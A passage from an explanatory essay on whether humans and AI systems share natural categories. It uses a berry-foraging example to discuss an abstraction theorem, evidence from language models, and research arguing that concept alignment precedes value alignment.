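In the clustered wood, the question of which common kind a berry resembles more comes close to meeting both conditions. Colour alone gives the right answer for 596 of the 600 berries, and so does skin. Once someone knows the answer, colour gives almost no further information about skin. Now suppose that another learner uses its own variable M, and that colour and skin are independent among berries with the same M. Colour and skin each still determine Λ, and two independent variables can both determine Λ only if it has a single value among those berries. M therefore determines Λ. In the mixed wood, colour and skin are already independent, so no informative category meets both conditions, and the theorem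 doesn't guarantee that the forager and the dyer share any category.

A critic can accept the theorem but question how often it applies, because it assumes that both learners predict the same observations. An agent that learns only what affects its reward may ignore most of them. Language models are also weak evidence for the hypothesis. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that they imitate people's compressed model of the world, not the world itself. A language model that has a category like "tree" may have learned it from people who already had it.

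Systems that learn from cameras and other sensors, with no human text or labels, would provide better evidence. If such systems could predict what happens in forests as well as people can, but nobody could recover anything like "tree" from their activations, the hypothesis would fail on one of its easiest cases.

### Whether concepts have to come before values

In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that people and AI systems have to align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can align their values. Some of the same researchers had earlier analysed the problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system watches what someone does and infers what she wants. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) shows that ignoring differences in concepts in this setting can lead to systematic mistakes about values.

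An assistant could make this mistake with the forager in the third wood. Only yellow, rough berries are bad there, but she avoids all rough ones. An assistant that assumes she distinguishes the colours will conclude that she dislikes red, rough berries, and may try to help by keeping them away from her. If it works out that she puts all rough berries in one category, it can infer that she wants to avoid getting ill and tell her that the red ones are safe.

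The example supports the claim that an assistant needs to know a person's categories, but not that it has to share them. This assistant is useful because its categories are finer than the forager's. If people's purposes help shape their concepts, an assistant probably can't learn the concepts entirely before the purposes. An assistant that knew nothing of what the forager wanted would struggle to work out which berries she treats as equivalent. The 2023 paper proposes inferring a person's concepts and values together.

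To test the stronger claim, researchers could find a subject on which a system's categories differ measurably from people's, then have the system predict people's choices in new situations where those categories matter. If it predicted as well as systems whose categories matched people's, and did so without first building a model of how people sort things, aligned concepts would not be a prerequisite.
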